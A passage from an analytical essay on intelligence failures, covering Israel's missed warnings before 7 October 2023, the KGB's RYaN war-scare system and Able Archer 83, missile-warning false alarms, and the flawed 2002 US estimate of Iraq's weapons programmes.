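*Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes what changed afterwards. The army's regional commands began to write their own analyses to compete with Aman's. The Mossad, the foreign ministry and the Shin Bet (the domestic security service) acquired research departments. Even so, only Aman had the responsibility and the means to give a complete picture. The commission had also wanted the prime minister to have an intelligence adviser who would coordinate the agencies and present a unified opinion. Several attempts to create this post failed because the agencies opposed it and prime ministers did not want anyone between them and the intelligence chiefs.

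Aman's new internal check was a devil's advocate office. Israelis often call it *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its staff read the assessments by Aman's research departments and write papers arguing against them. They also write about sudden changes for the worse that nobody else expects, so that someone has thought them through. Their memos go directly to the head of Aman and the main decision-makers, so the analysts they criticise cannot hold the memos back. Kuperwasser writes that the office recruits experienced officers whom the analysts respect, since nobody would pay attention to a weak critic. Separately, any analyst may write a "different opinion" memo criticising the department's conclusion, and senior officers are not supposed to hold it against the writer. Analysts seldom do this, and Kuperwasser suggests the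 reason may be that the official assessment already includes their views. Some may also have doubted that writing one was safe.

Kuperwasser had recently headed Aman's research division for five years, so his description comes from someone whose work the office was supposed to criticise. He thought keeping national intelligence inside the army had caused no problems in practice. American intelligence agencies considered a similar programme after 1973, but Marchio (2023) notes in *Analytical Tradecraft* that hardly anyone remembers it.

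Because the office exists to dissent, readers learn almost nothing from the mere fact that it disagrees. As a hypothetical example, suppose it writes against the prevailing assessment 90 percent of the time when the assessment is right and 95 percent of the time when it is wrong. A reader who put the chance of war at 5 percent before opening the memo should then raise that estimate to only about 5.3 percent. To learn more, readers have to study the office's reasons, and a busy commander may not.

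### Hamas's plan

On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur attack, about 5,000 Palestinian attackers led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, broke through the border fence. They killed nearly 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. For five years, Israeli intelligence had had a version of Hamas's plan, which Israelis called "Jericho Wall". It described overrunning the army's Gaza Division, which guarded the border, and attacking nearby towns and bases.

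The history of the plan inside the army comes mainly from the military's inquiries and from testimony to a review led by Roni Numa, a retired major general. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports much of that testimony, and Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* summarises the inquiries the army published in February 2025.

| Date | What happened to the plan |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Israeli intelligence obtains an early, general version and informs the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu |
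| May 2022 | Aman obtains a more detailed version |
| July 2022 | Yaron Finkelman, a senior operations officer, orders preparations for war based on the plan, but nothing follows |
| November 2022 | Southern Command mentions a large ground assault on one page of a document of about 60, and calls it a "raid" |
| January 2023 | Herzi Halevi, the new chief of staff, visits Southern Command, and nobody tells him about the plan |
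| Late September 2023 | Officers defer further discussion until after the autumn holidays |

Like the Concept of 1973, the prevailing view of Hamas rested on claims about both what the enemy wanted and what it could do. Hamas supposedly preferred governing Gaza, and the income from Gazans who worked in Israel, to a major war, and lacked the strength for a large ground attack. The army's worst-case scenario involved only a few dozen infiltrators, so the captured plan looked like a fantasy. Hamas encouraged this view by keeping out of smaller conflicts and seeming interested in a long truce. It had trained for the attack, but Israeli officers thought the exercises were for show.

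### The people who disagreed

In the summer of 2023, a sergeant in Unit 8200, Aman's eavesdropping unit, compared the plan with Hamas's training exercises and warned that Hamas was practising the same attack. Published accounts call her V. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer answered that the scenario was "completely imaginary". By late September she was more worried and wrote again, telling senior intelligence officers that the plan was "no longer a plan only on paper" and that Hamas already had forces that knew how to carry it out. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* reports that the division's officer thought a raid unlikely and put off discussing it until after the holiday of Sukkot. The army later discharged him.

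Young conscripts, most of them women, watched the border through cameras. They saw people with maps approach the fence and dig beside it, at first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly. A superior told one lookout that these people were farmers. Another commander threatened a lookout with a court martial if she kept talking about "nonsense". Hanauer and Connell think that the lookouts' rank and sex both made it easier for officers to disregard them.

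By then, Hanauer and Connell report, the devil's advocate office had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists, far too few to examine every threat to Israel. But its head also warned that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because it believed the strategic situation was changing. He wrote to senior political and military officials on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an Aman meeting on the 26th, and presented his case to the head of Aman on the 27th. The office had done what it was designed to do, but its warnings had no visible effect on the army's deployment.

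He predicted a confrontation, which could have meant rocket fire or attempted kidnappings, but he did not predict an invasion by thousands of men and could not give a date. V had the operational plan and evidence that Hamas was rehearsing it, while the office had an argument about why Hamas might act now. Together, the evidence and the argument would have made a much stronger case than either did separately.

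Critics also had to compete with "red teams", groups the army set up in September to question its assumptions and re-examine whether Hamas was deterred. The teams reported at the end of the month and largely agreed with the prevailing view that Hamas's leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, was acting pragmatically. They were to submit further conclusions in November. A commander who had heard from both the critics and the red teams could reasonably have thought that the prevailing view had held up to the challenge he had asked for.

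The other checks from the 1970s did no better. In early September, some of Southern Command's own analysts said that the attempts to breach the fence showed Hamas was willing to escalate. The command's top intelligence officer replied, "It's not going to happen." The Shin Bet had also known of Hamas's plan since 2018, but the agency's own inquiry found that it had not considered the plan a realistic threat, Michigan Public (2025) reports. Aman and the Shin Bet had therefore reached the same wrong conclusion, apparently from similar information and with the same assumptions about Hamas. It was also unclear which agency was supposed to warn of a war from Gaza. According to Lawfare, this task remained mainly with the Shin Bet, which was built to stop terrorist attacks, while Aman had a secondary role.

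### Why the warnings failed

In both years, the warnings contradicted a belief that suited the government. Three months before the attack, Netanyahu had ordered the army to concentrate on Iran, the Lebanese group Hezbollah and the West Bank, and to keep Gaza calm. If V was right, the army would have had to move troops back. This seems consistent with Jervis's view that leaders resist intelligence that complicates their policies.

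Officers also kept the plan from people who might have asked for those troops. Halevi had been head of Aman and commander of Southern Command, but he did not learn of it until after the attack. Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan* reports that Shlomi Binder, who then headed the army's Operations Division, was not briefed either. Some officers who saw the 2022 version were not told that Israel had found its core in 2018. Sources familiar with the Numa review said that Southern Command might have requested more forces had it known that Hamas had been developing the plan for five or six years. A plan that an enemy has improved for that long is much better evidence of intention than a single document.

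Hanauer and Connell also blame the way people expressed their warnings. Some only reported what they had seen, others said that something might be changing, and a few said outright that an invasion was coming. They argue that standard terms for probability and confidence would have made the reports harder to dismiss. That may be true of the lookouts, whose separate observations someone needed to combine. But V had written plainly, and the officer who rejected her warning understood it. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger devil's advocate office could have persuaded senior commanders.

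A more practical fault was that nobody had to respond to a warning. The head of Aman could listen to his devil's advocate on 27 September without writing down why he disagreed or what evidence would change his mind, and without taking any precaution in the meantime. Posting a few more companies along the border over the holiday would have been a much smaller step than calling up the reserves in 1973, and it would have made sense even at a fairly low probability of attack.

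Israel's last chance to anticipate the attack came in the early hours of 7 October, when several dozen Hamas members switched on Israeli SIM cards and Israeli commanders discussed this by telephone. Finkelman, who now led Southern Command, had concluded in 2022 that Hamas could achieve surprise if Israel mistook an attack for a drill or misread the reasons for Hamas's heightened readiness. According to Zitun, Finkelman made both mistakes himself at three that morning. Halevi asked Aman to re-examine its information without assuming that Hamas wanted calm. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request from a senior leader for an alternative analysis of Gaza. The attack began at about half past six.

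### What the inquiries found

The army's investigators concluded in February 2025 that Aman had suffered from an "illusion of certainty" (quoted in Zitun, *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*) and that its officers had preferred harmony to debate. They also claimed that nobody had detected any sign of the attack beforehand, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". That may be true if it means that nobody knew the date. Otherwise V's messages contradict it, and so does the investigators' own finding of at least ten warning signs in two years.

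Later reviews were harsher. According to Israel National News, a committee under another retired general, Sami Turgeman, reported in November 2025 that the army's failure to deal with Jericho Wall was one of six main causes and that the surprise had not come from a lack of intelligence. In July 2026 Numa said he had been shocked to find serious people in intelligence units who believed that speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners. A transcript can preserve a speaker's words but lose the tone and cultural references that an experienced listener would use to understand them. Numa did not say that a particular warning had been lost in this way, and in V's case a human analyst had understood the material and told her superiors.

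In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026), a former head of Aman's department for Palestinian affairs, reports Bar-Joseph's view that many people inside Aman warned of war in 1973 and Zeira ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. If Bar-Joseph is right, conformity in Aman had become worse even though the agency had spent half a century teaching its officers about the Concept. A devil's advocate can supply an argument that nobody else is making, but cannot easily make up for the absence of other doubters.

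These inquiries reveal much less about the politicians, because the army was examining itself and Numa's mandate excluded the political leadership. Netanyahu blocked an independent state commission like the one Agranat had led. On 25 November 2026 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, voted by 65 to 50 to advance a bill that would create one with five members, though the bill still had to pass three more readings (The Straits Times, 2026, *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry*). Junior staff may have remained afraid to speak up after the attack. In August 2026 the October Council, a group campaigning for a state inquiry, cited soldiers, lookouts and security officials who said that personnel still feared raising warnings (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026, *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns*).

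## The KGB's computer model of nuclear war risk, and missile-warning false alarms

In 1973 Israeli analysts explained away signs of an attack because they already believed that none was coming. By contrast, the chiefs of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, thought the United States might launch a surprise nuclear strike, and from 1981 they ordered officers abroad to look for signs of one. This was Operation RYaN, after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". The officers sent in reports about blood banks and air bases. The KGB also had a separate computer program that expressed Soviet power relative to American power as a number. Writers often treat the operation and the program as one thing, partly because American intelligence called both VRYAN, with an extra letter for "surprise".

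### The model and its score

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, gives the most detailed public account of the program. The board, which advises the American president on intelligence, read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It had not seen the program's data, so the report's figures show what American intelligence had heard about the program, which may differ from what the KGB built. Censors removed most of the report's sources from the declassified text.

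According to the advisory board, the KGB developed the program in the mid-1970s and put it into service in 1979. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without such a program. The program's roughly 40,000 weighted elements covered the military, economic and political factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The program set total US power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. The Politburo received reports about once a month.

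| Soviet score (United States = 100) | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score the program gave in 1984 |
| Below 40 | The KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The report also contains a claim, from a redacted source, that Moscow would attack first within a few weeks if the score fell below 40. But the board found no military plan tied to the program, and no sign that the Politburo had prepared for such a score.

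A score of 45 measured relative strength, not the probability of war. The KGB's analysts turned it into a warning by assuming that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. Nobody could test that assumption, because no country had launched a nuclear strike on another nuclear power. The closest historical case was evidence against it, since the United States had a much greater nuclear advantage in 1962, yet Kennedy chose to blockade Cuba rather than attack it. With no past cases to learn from, the experts who set the model's 40,000 weights had to rely on their own opinions. Factors that decide a war lasting years, such as the size of the labour force, may also matter little in one that could be over in an hour.

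Because the program fixed American power at 100, the Soviet score could fall even as Soviet power grew. Suppose Soviet power stood at 60 and then grew by 10 percent while American power grew by 30. The score would drop to about 51, well below the level the KGB thought safe, although neither country had moved closer to war.

Still, the worry behind the model had some basis. Only 15 to 18 percent of Soviet missile submarines were normally on patrol or on their way there, and no long-range bombers were ready to take off at short notice. American analysts ran simulations to approximate the Soviet program. These suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans required. The board suspected that a computer model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

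### How the reports came to confirm the fear

Yuri Andropov, then the KGB's chairman, announced the collection effort in two secret speeches in 1981. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents, obtained the texts from the KGB's archive in Ukraine. Andropov told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". He wanted early warning because the time for a last-minute decision was shrinking. NATO planned to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany from late 1983, and Andropov told a West German politician that they could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, compared with thirty for a missile from America. The KGB estimated that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the strike, so Moscow would have days to respond if KGB officers could detect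 that decision.

The KGB had no agent who could report such a decision from the White House, so it listed signs that an officer in the street might notice. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, introduces the East German copies of this list, which eventually had 292 indicators. Some were sensible, such as orders to deploy nuclear weapons and activity around the president's airborne command post. Others included a full car park at the White House, officials suddenly leaving dinners, blood drives and the mass slaughter of cattle. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, thinks the KGB based much of the list on the German invasion of 1941 and on how the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would prepare for war. But a president planning a surprise missile strike would not need to order a mass slaughter of cattle first, and might well avoid it for fear of being noticed.

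Moscow sent its instructions to the London station in February 1983 and required a report every two weeks, even when there was nothing new. According to the advisory board, none of the officers assigned to the work believed that an American surprise attack was near. Two of them told the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken. But the officers kept sending whatever they could find, because the rules required them to report alarming information even if they doubted it.

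The reports to Moscow left out the doubts. In March 1984 the head of the London station had an officer report a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England. The story came from a British newspaper, but it reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". That month a junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC broadcast. KGB field reports customarily gave no specific source, so a reader in Moscow could easily have mistaken either message for secret intelligence.

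Moscow then rewarded the reports it liked. London had sent a story about a local campaign for blood donors, which met the requirement to watch for blood drives, and headquarters praised it as especially interesting. The official running the programme called Czechoslovak reports on the American civil emergency agency "priceless". Moscow also passed alarming items from elsewhere to London to encourage the officers there. The stations were all answering the same questionnaire, written by people who already feared an attack, so the apparent corroboration showed mainly that they had read the same instructions.

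The totals were just as hard to interpret. Schaefer and colleagues found no sign that the KGB had ranked or weighted the indicators, and no stated number that would mean an attack was coming. Suppose each of the 292 indicators had a 5 percent chance of turning up in a peaceful fortnight. Officers would find about 15 on average if they watched all of them, but only about 7 if they watched half. Doubling the number of indicators watched would double the count, even if American intentions had not changed. The count could warn of war only if someone first worked out how many signs to expect in peacetime and then checked whether the number had risen.

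This account is limited by its sources, since many of the details about London seem to come from one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for British intelligence. But Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, recalled that the programme consisted essentially of regular reports that no country was planning to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. If most reports were like that, they should have calmed the leadership, and the cycle was weaker than Gordievsky believed.

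### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations between the superpowers were already very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and the first Pershing II missiles were due in West Germany within weeks. NATO held the exercise every year, but this one used new procedures for sending nuclear orders and moved the imaginary forces through each stage of alert, whereas earlier scenarios had kept them at general alert throughout. The KGB's February instructions had warned that an attack might come under cover of manoeuvres.

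The advisory board called the Soviet reaction unparalleled in scale. Soviet commanders put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert, flew more than 36 intelligence missions and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. They suspended other military flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. American intelligence did not put these facts together until long after the exercise. The board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally placed its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", though it found the depth of Soviet concern hard to gauge.

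The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, uses East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records to argue that Soviet leaders never thought the Able Archer exercise might hide an attack. In September the East German defence minister briefed his country's leader on the coming exercise without expressing alarm. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page about it. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. Soviet monitors listened every hour to a test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order. When the Politburo next met, on 15 November, it discussed domestic business. It could meet quickly when its members saw a crisis, as it had the day after the airliner was shot down.

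In *The 1983 War Scare*, Nate Jones (2013), a researcher at the National Security Archive, argues that Soviet leaders were both afraid and making propaganda. The Archive later added evidence from the Soviet side. On 19 November the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real preparations for aggression. Three months later the General Staff's confidential journal made the same point. The journal article is better evidence of what the military thought, because it was written for Soviet officers, while Ustinov had an obvious propaganda motive.

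Witnesses are of limited help because the same people support both sides. General Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces, told the Archive that his unit had gone on combat alert during the exercise. He also told an interviewer cited by Miles that Soviet commanders knew it was only an exercise. An intelligence source quoted General Sergei Akhromeyev in 1984 as saying that war was "imminent", but in 1991 Akhromeyev said nobody had thought so. Jones points out that Akhromeyev did not remember the name Able Archer but did recall Autumn Forge, the larger series of manoeuvres that included it, as among the most dangerous. Officials who say they never heard of Able Archer may therefore have worried about it under another name. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, is Miles's source for the claim that the White House kept the president out of the exercise to avoid alarming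 Moscow. But he told the advisory board that he didn't remember hearing anything about it.

The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. The Archive concedes that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch, and Miles accepts that some Soviet units raised their alert. He attributes this to the exercise and to the 7 November national holiday, and says the alert ended on 9 November, the day the NATO scenario turned to nuclear weapons. The board thought it had lasted until about the 11th. Most likely, Soviet commanders took precautions against an attack they considered improbable, while the political leaders paid little attention. Those precautions could still have been dangerous if the Americans had responded with their own. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American one. The board said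 the officers in charge of the exercise had acted correctly, but from instinct, because nobody had told them that the Soviets might be afraid.

Washington had not been told either. U.S. intelligence estimates of May and August 1984 stated "We believe strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of war, yet the May estimate also admitted that the agencies had inadequate information about those leaders' state of mind. In June the CIA's director, William Casey, disagreed in a memorandum to Reagan. He pointed out that Moscow was taking burdensome precautions, such as delaying the return home of troops who had finished their service, and argued that governments seldom accept such burdens for propaganda.

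The advisory board wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation and weigh both how likely it was and how much harm would follow if the United States wrongly rejected it. It did not ask for more dissent notes or rival teams. A president who saw only a 20 percent chance that Soviet fear was real could still have decided to tone down the next exercise, because the drawbacks would be very small compared with an accidental war. The strong single conclusion of 1984 gave Reagan no reason to consider doing so.

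### Who in Moscow relied on the system

Andropov was the system's main sponsor, but he had doubts. In July 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the head of the East German security service, that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He thought it wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without fighting, and added, "Maybe I am wrong." In May 1983, after Andropov had become the Soviet leader, his foreign minister told the Politburo that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason.

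Several people who had to run the system trusted it less. Markus Wolf, the East German foreign intelligence chief, called RYaN a burdensome waste of time, although his service did more for it than any other Soviet ally's. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a senior KGB officer, spoke to Wolf about how to avoid being deceived by the indicators. Vadim Zagladin, a Communist Party foreign-policy official, said in 1985 that American computers had mistaken geese for Soviet missiles, and he saw no reason to trust Soviet computers more. Gordievsky himself later said that Soviet intelligence professionals had not taken the warning system seriously.

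Miles also shows that the KGB had not finished building the system by the time of Able Archer, so its output could not have led anyone to start a war then. KGB officials described RYaN as a scientific investigation into using computers to analyse intelligence, and housed it in a research institute. That autumn Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's foreign intelligence chief, told the East Germans that the central decisions had not yet been made. The list of 292 indicators was not complete until 1986.

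This is strong evidence against the idea that RYaN's computers set off a crisis in November 1983. It reveals much less about the older program that scored the balance of power, because the documents Miles quotes concern a system for sifting indicators. The advisory board described a program that had been running since 1979, and Gordievsky also mentioned a large model of the balance of forces at the Ministry of Defence. Outsiders may have mistaken separate projects for one. No monthly score from 1983 has been found, so nobody can say what number the Politburo saw before the exercise, or whether its members read it. The KGB's main archive in Moscow remains closed, and KGB officers may not have told their allies everything.

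### Three false alarms

Both superpowers also had systems to detect missiles already in flight. Their warnings were more frightening than the output of the KGB's model because they indicated an attack under way, but people could check them much faster. A Senate inquiry counted 147 false indications of a possible missile attack in the United States over the eighteen months to June 1980. Most never went beyond the duty officers, who in effect had a record of how often the systems were wrong.

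| Date | What the displays showed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack on North America | Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system |
| 3 June 1980 | Incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing | A faulty computer chip put twos where there should have been zeros |
| 26 September 1983 | One American missile approaching the Soviet Union, then four more | Soviet satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames |

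In November 1979, a false warning of a missile attack appeared at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, and at the Pentagon. Officers held a telephone conference and asked the satellite and radar stations directly what they could see. The stations reported no missiles, and the alarm ended after about six minutes. By then, fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him on board.

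Jones quotes a more alarming story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later directed the CIA. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, woke at three in the morning to a call from his military assistant, who said some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He waited for confirmation before calling Carter and told the assistant to make sure American bombers were taking off. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Just before Brzezinski was due to call Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates dates this to 9 November 1979, but that alarm happened on a weekday morning. The story better fits the June 1980 alarm, which came in the middle of the night.

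On that night in June, duty officers became suspicious because the displays at different command posts did not agree. Bomber crews started their engines as a precaution while officers compared the displays with the sensor data in a telephone conference. NORAD's satellites and radars had detected nothing. The same fault recurred three days later, and engineers traced it to the chip, which was in the equipment that passed NORAD's warnings to the other command posts. If both kinds of sensor had reported only through that equipment, the chip could have corrupted both messages, so the officers also needed another route to the sensors.

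The response to the Soviet alarm of September 1983 depended more on one man. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when the new satellite system reported launches from the United States. The system gave at most 25 minutes' warning, and ground radar could not confirm an attack until the missiles rose above its horizon. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew the satellites had gone into service with faults. An officer with a strong automation bias would have reported an attack. The radars later detected no missiles.

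Petrov reasoned that the enemy would not attack in that way. Similar reasoning had misled analysts about Khrushchev in 1962 and Egypt in 1973. His guess was less risky than theirs because radar would show within minutes whether he was right, perhaps in time for the leadership to act if he was wrong. Miles notes that the General Staff accepted Petrov's judgement at once, and argues that commanders who really expected an American attack would have challenged it. They may also have accepted it because they distrusted the satellites, as Miles acknowledges.

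### Why a forecast has no radar

Petrov's satellite warning concerned whether missiles were in the air at that moment, so an instrument with different weaknesses, such as radar, could check it. The KGB's score of 45 concerned what American leaders might decide at some unspecified time, and radar could not detect a decision that might not have been made yet. A second computer model could have recalculated the score, but it would probably have used the same planning figures and the same assumption about what a stronger United States would do.

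Events could not quickly show whether the KGB's model was wrong. Petrov would know within half an hour if the satellite warning was false, but the absence of an attack could mean either that the model was wrong or that the United States had postponed its plans. Soviet precautions made the model even harder to test. On 11 November, as the alert ended, Ustinov told military leaders that "no enemy intrigues will catch us unawares". Someone who believed that could take the absence of an attack as proof that the alert had deterred one, and could then count each quiet month as support for the model, whether or not there had ever been a danger.

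The short flight time of the Pershing II made forecasts more tempting, even though they were harder to check. A leader with six minutes may not have time to wait for a second sensor, as one with thirty could, and will be drawn to a forecast that offers a week's notice. But a pre-emptive strike based on that forecast would have meant starting a nuclear war to prevent an attack that the other side might never decide to launch.

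The best available check on the forecast was Rupp, who could read NATO documents and talk to the people who wrote them. He could see whether the alliance was planning a war, which no count of blood donors could reveal. The advisory board thought that Soviet fear had faded by late 1984 partly because the attack that some leaders had expected for more than two years had not come. The KGB nevertheless went on expanding the programme that year, creating a new division with 300 posts, and its officers were still filing monthly reports in 1989. Schaefer and colleagues recount that a September 1987 report on signs of a sudden nuclear attack included NATO's elimination of its own missiles.

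## Iraq's weapons, 2002–2003, and the reformed estimates of 2011

In the autumn of 2002 President George W. Bush asked Congress to authorise an invasion of Iraq, arguing chiefly that its ruler, Saddam Hussein, had chemical and biological weapons and was working on nuclear ones. The American intelligence agencies had no recent joint estimate of these programmes. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, part of a later Senate report, dates their last thorough assessment to December 2000. Senators asked for a new estimate during the debate about war, and the agencies wrote about 90 pages in less than a month, finishing on 1 October. Congress authorised the war ten days later.

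The estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), was wrong in almost all its important judgments. American and British troops invaded in March 2003, and a large American-led team, the Iraq Survey Group, then searched the country for the weapons.

| Judgement in the estimate | Stated confidence | Main evidence | What the searchers concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq has biological weapons, and mobile plants to make them | High that it has the weapons | One informant, code-named Curveball | Iraq probably destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992, and no mobile plants existed |
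| Iraq has chemical weapons, probably 100 to 500 tons | High that it has the weapons | Gaps in Iraqi records, and satellite pictures of ammunition depots | No significant stocks |
| Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear programme and will probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | Purchases of aluminium tubes | Iraq had not tried to rebuild it since 1991 |

US intelligence agencies had low confidence about when Saddam would use weapons of mass destruction and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda, the questions most relevant to whether to invade. They wrote that he seemed to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States because discovery would strengthen Washington's case for war. They thought he would be more likely to attack if he feared that his regime was about to fall, which a careful reader could have taken as an argument against invading.

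Saddam had given the analysts good reason for suspicion. He had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors discovered that he had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than American analysts had thought. He then obstructed the inspectors until they left in 1998. The fullest account of what went wrong is the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005), by a panel that Bush appointed under the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb. *Case Study* accepts that analysts could reasonably start by assuming that Saddam still had weapons, but finds that they came to demand proof that he had none. They treated Iraqi denials as cover stories and fruitless searches as signs of good concealment, so no finding could count against their theory. In twelve years they did not produce a single paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons.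 Saddam did not tell even his senior generals that he had none until late 2002, and they were surprised.

### The aluminium tubes

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium gas by spinning it at very high speed inside a cylinder called a rotor. In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes that could serve as rotors, and the CIA concluded that this was their purpose. The Department of Energy, which had the government's best nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely to be casings for an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq already made.

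This was largely a technical question that the agencies could have answered. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that its rocket used the same alloy, and the new tubes had exactly the same dimensions as the old ones. The army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which advised the CIA on conventional weapons, nevertheless judged the tubes highly unlikely to be rocket casings. Its two rocket analysts did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions, although the Energy Department had circulated them in August 2001. The rocket was probably a copy of an Italian one, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications. The CIA rejected the idea in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

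The tubes also made poor rotors. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of that size to make enough uranium for one bomb a year, and it was ordering enough tubes for at least 100,000. The Energy Department pointed out that no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run so many. It did look suspicious that Iraq demanded much greater precision than an ordinary rocket needs. The Survey Group later attributed this to engineers who were under pressure to improve the rocket's accuracy and feared their superiors. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who returned to Iraq in late 2002 and could visit its factories, also concluded independently before the war that the tubes were for rockets.

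The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote a long dissent in the estimate. It thought the evidence was inadequate to show that Iraq had a coherent programme to build a bomb, and it refused to predict when Iraq would have one. It deferred to the Energy Department's experts on the tubes. In an annex, it called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The documents behind the best-known report, about Niger, proved to be forgeries. In its own, much weaker dissent, the Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, citing other purchases, the reassembling of nuclear scientists and the African reports.

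The summary's phrase "most agencies" therefore hid a serious flaw in the argument. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have reached their conclusion without the tubes, while the Energy Department reached the same conclusion despite rejecting the tubes as evidence. Anyone who trusted the Energy Department about centrifuges and the CIA about the weakness of the other evidence should have concluded that there was no case. The drafting process gave every agency an equal vote, so the FBI's opinion on centrifuges counted as much as the Energy Department's.

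### Curveball

Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Pentagon's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports of what he had told German intelligence. He described germ-weapon plants mounted on vehicles and an accident in 1998 that had killed twelve workers. The Germans would not let the Americans question him, and said that he spoke no English. The Pentagon's officers did not try to check his credibility, because they regarded themselves as a "conduit" and left that to the analysts. CIA analysts could judge only whether his plants would work and whether his story fitted what they knew. The estimate called him "credible", apparently in the sense that his designs were technically plausible, but most readers would have taken the word to mean that he was honest.

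There were early reasons to doubt Curveball, the Iraqi defector who described mobile weapons labs. An American who met him in May 2000 noticed that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite pictures showed a wall across the route the labs supposedly took. Analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In April 2002 another foreign service warned the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still believed much of his reporting.

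Three other informants appeared to support him, but each had supplied only one report about mobile plants. One retracted his story in October 2003. Another, introduced by an Iraqi exile group, was already known to be a fabricator. The Pentagon's intelligence service issued a warning about him in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, so analysts had to remember the warning. Within two months they were using the report again.

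Curveball's story also influenced judgements about chemical weapons, which he had never mentioned. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commissioners that he and his colleagues had been drifting towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. They changed direction because they reasoned that a country hiding germ weapons was probably hiding chemical ones as well. The other main evidence was satellite pictures of lorries at ammunition depots, which seemed to show a burst of activity. The analysts did not know that American satellites had more than doubled their coverage of suspected weapons sites in 2001 and 2002, so the apparent increase was partly due to the extra pictures. The KGB could have raised its count of war signs in the same way, by watching more of them.

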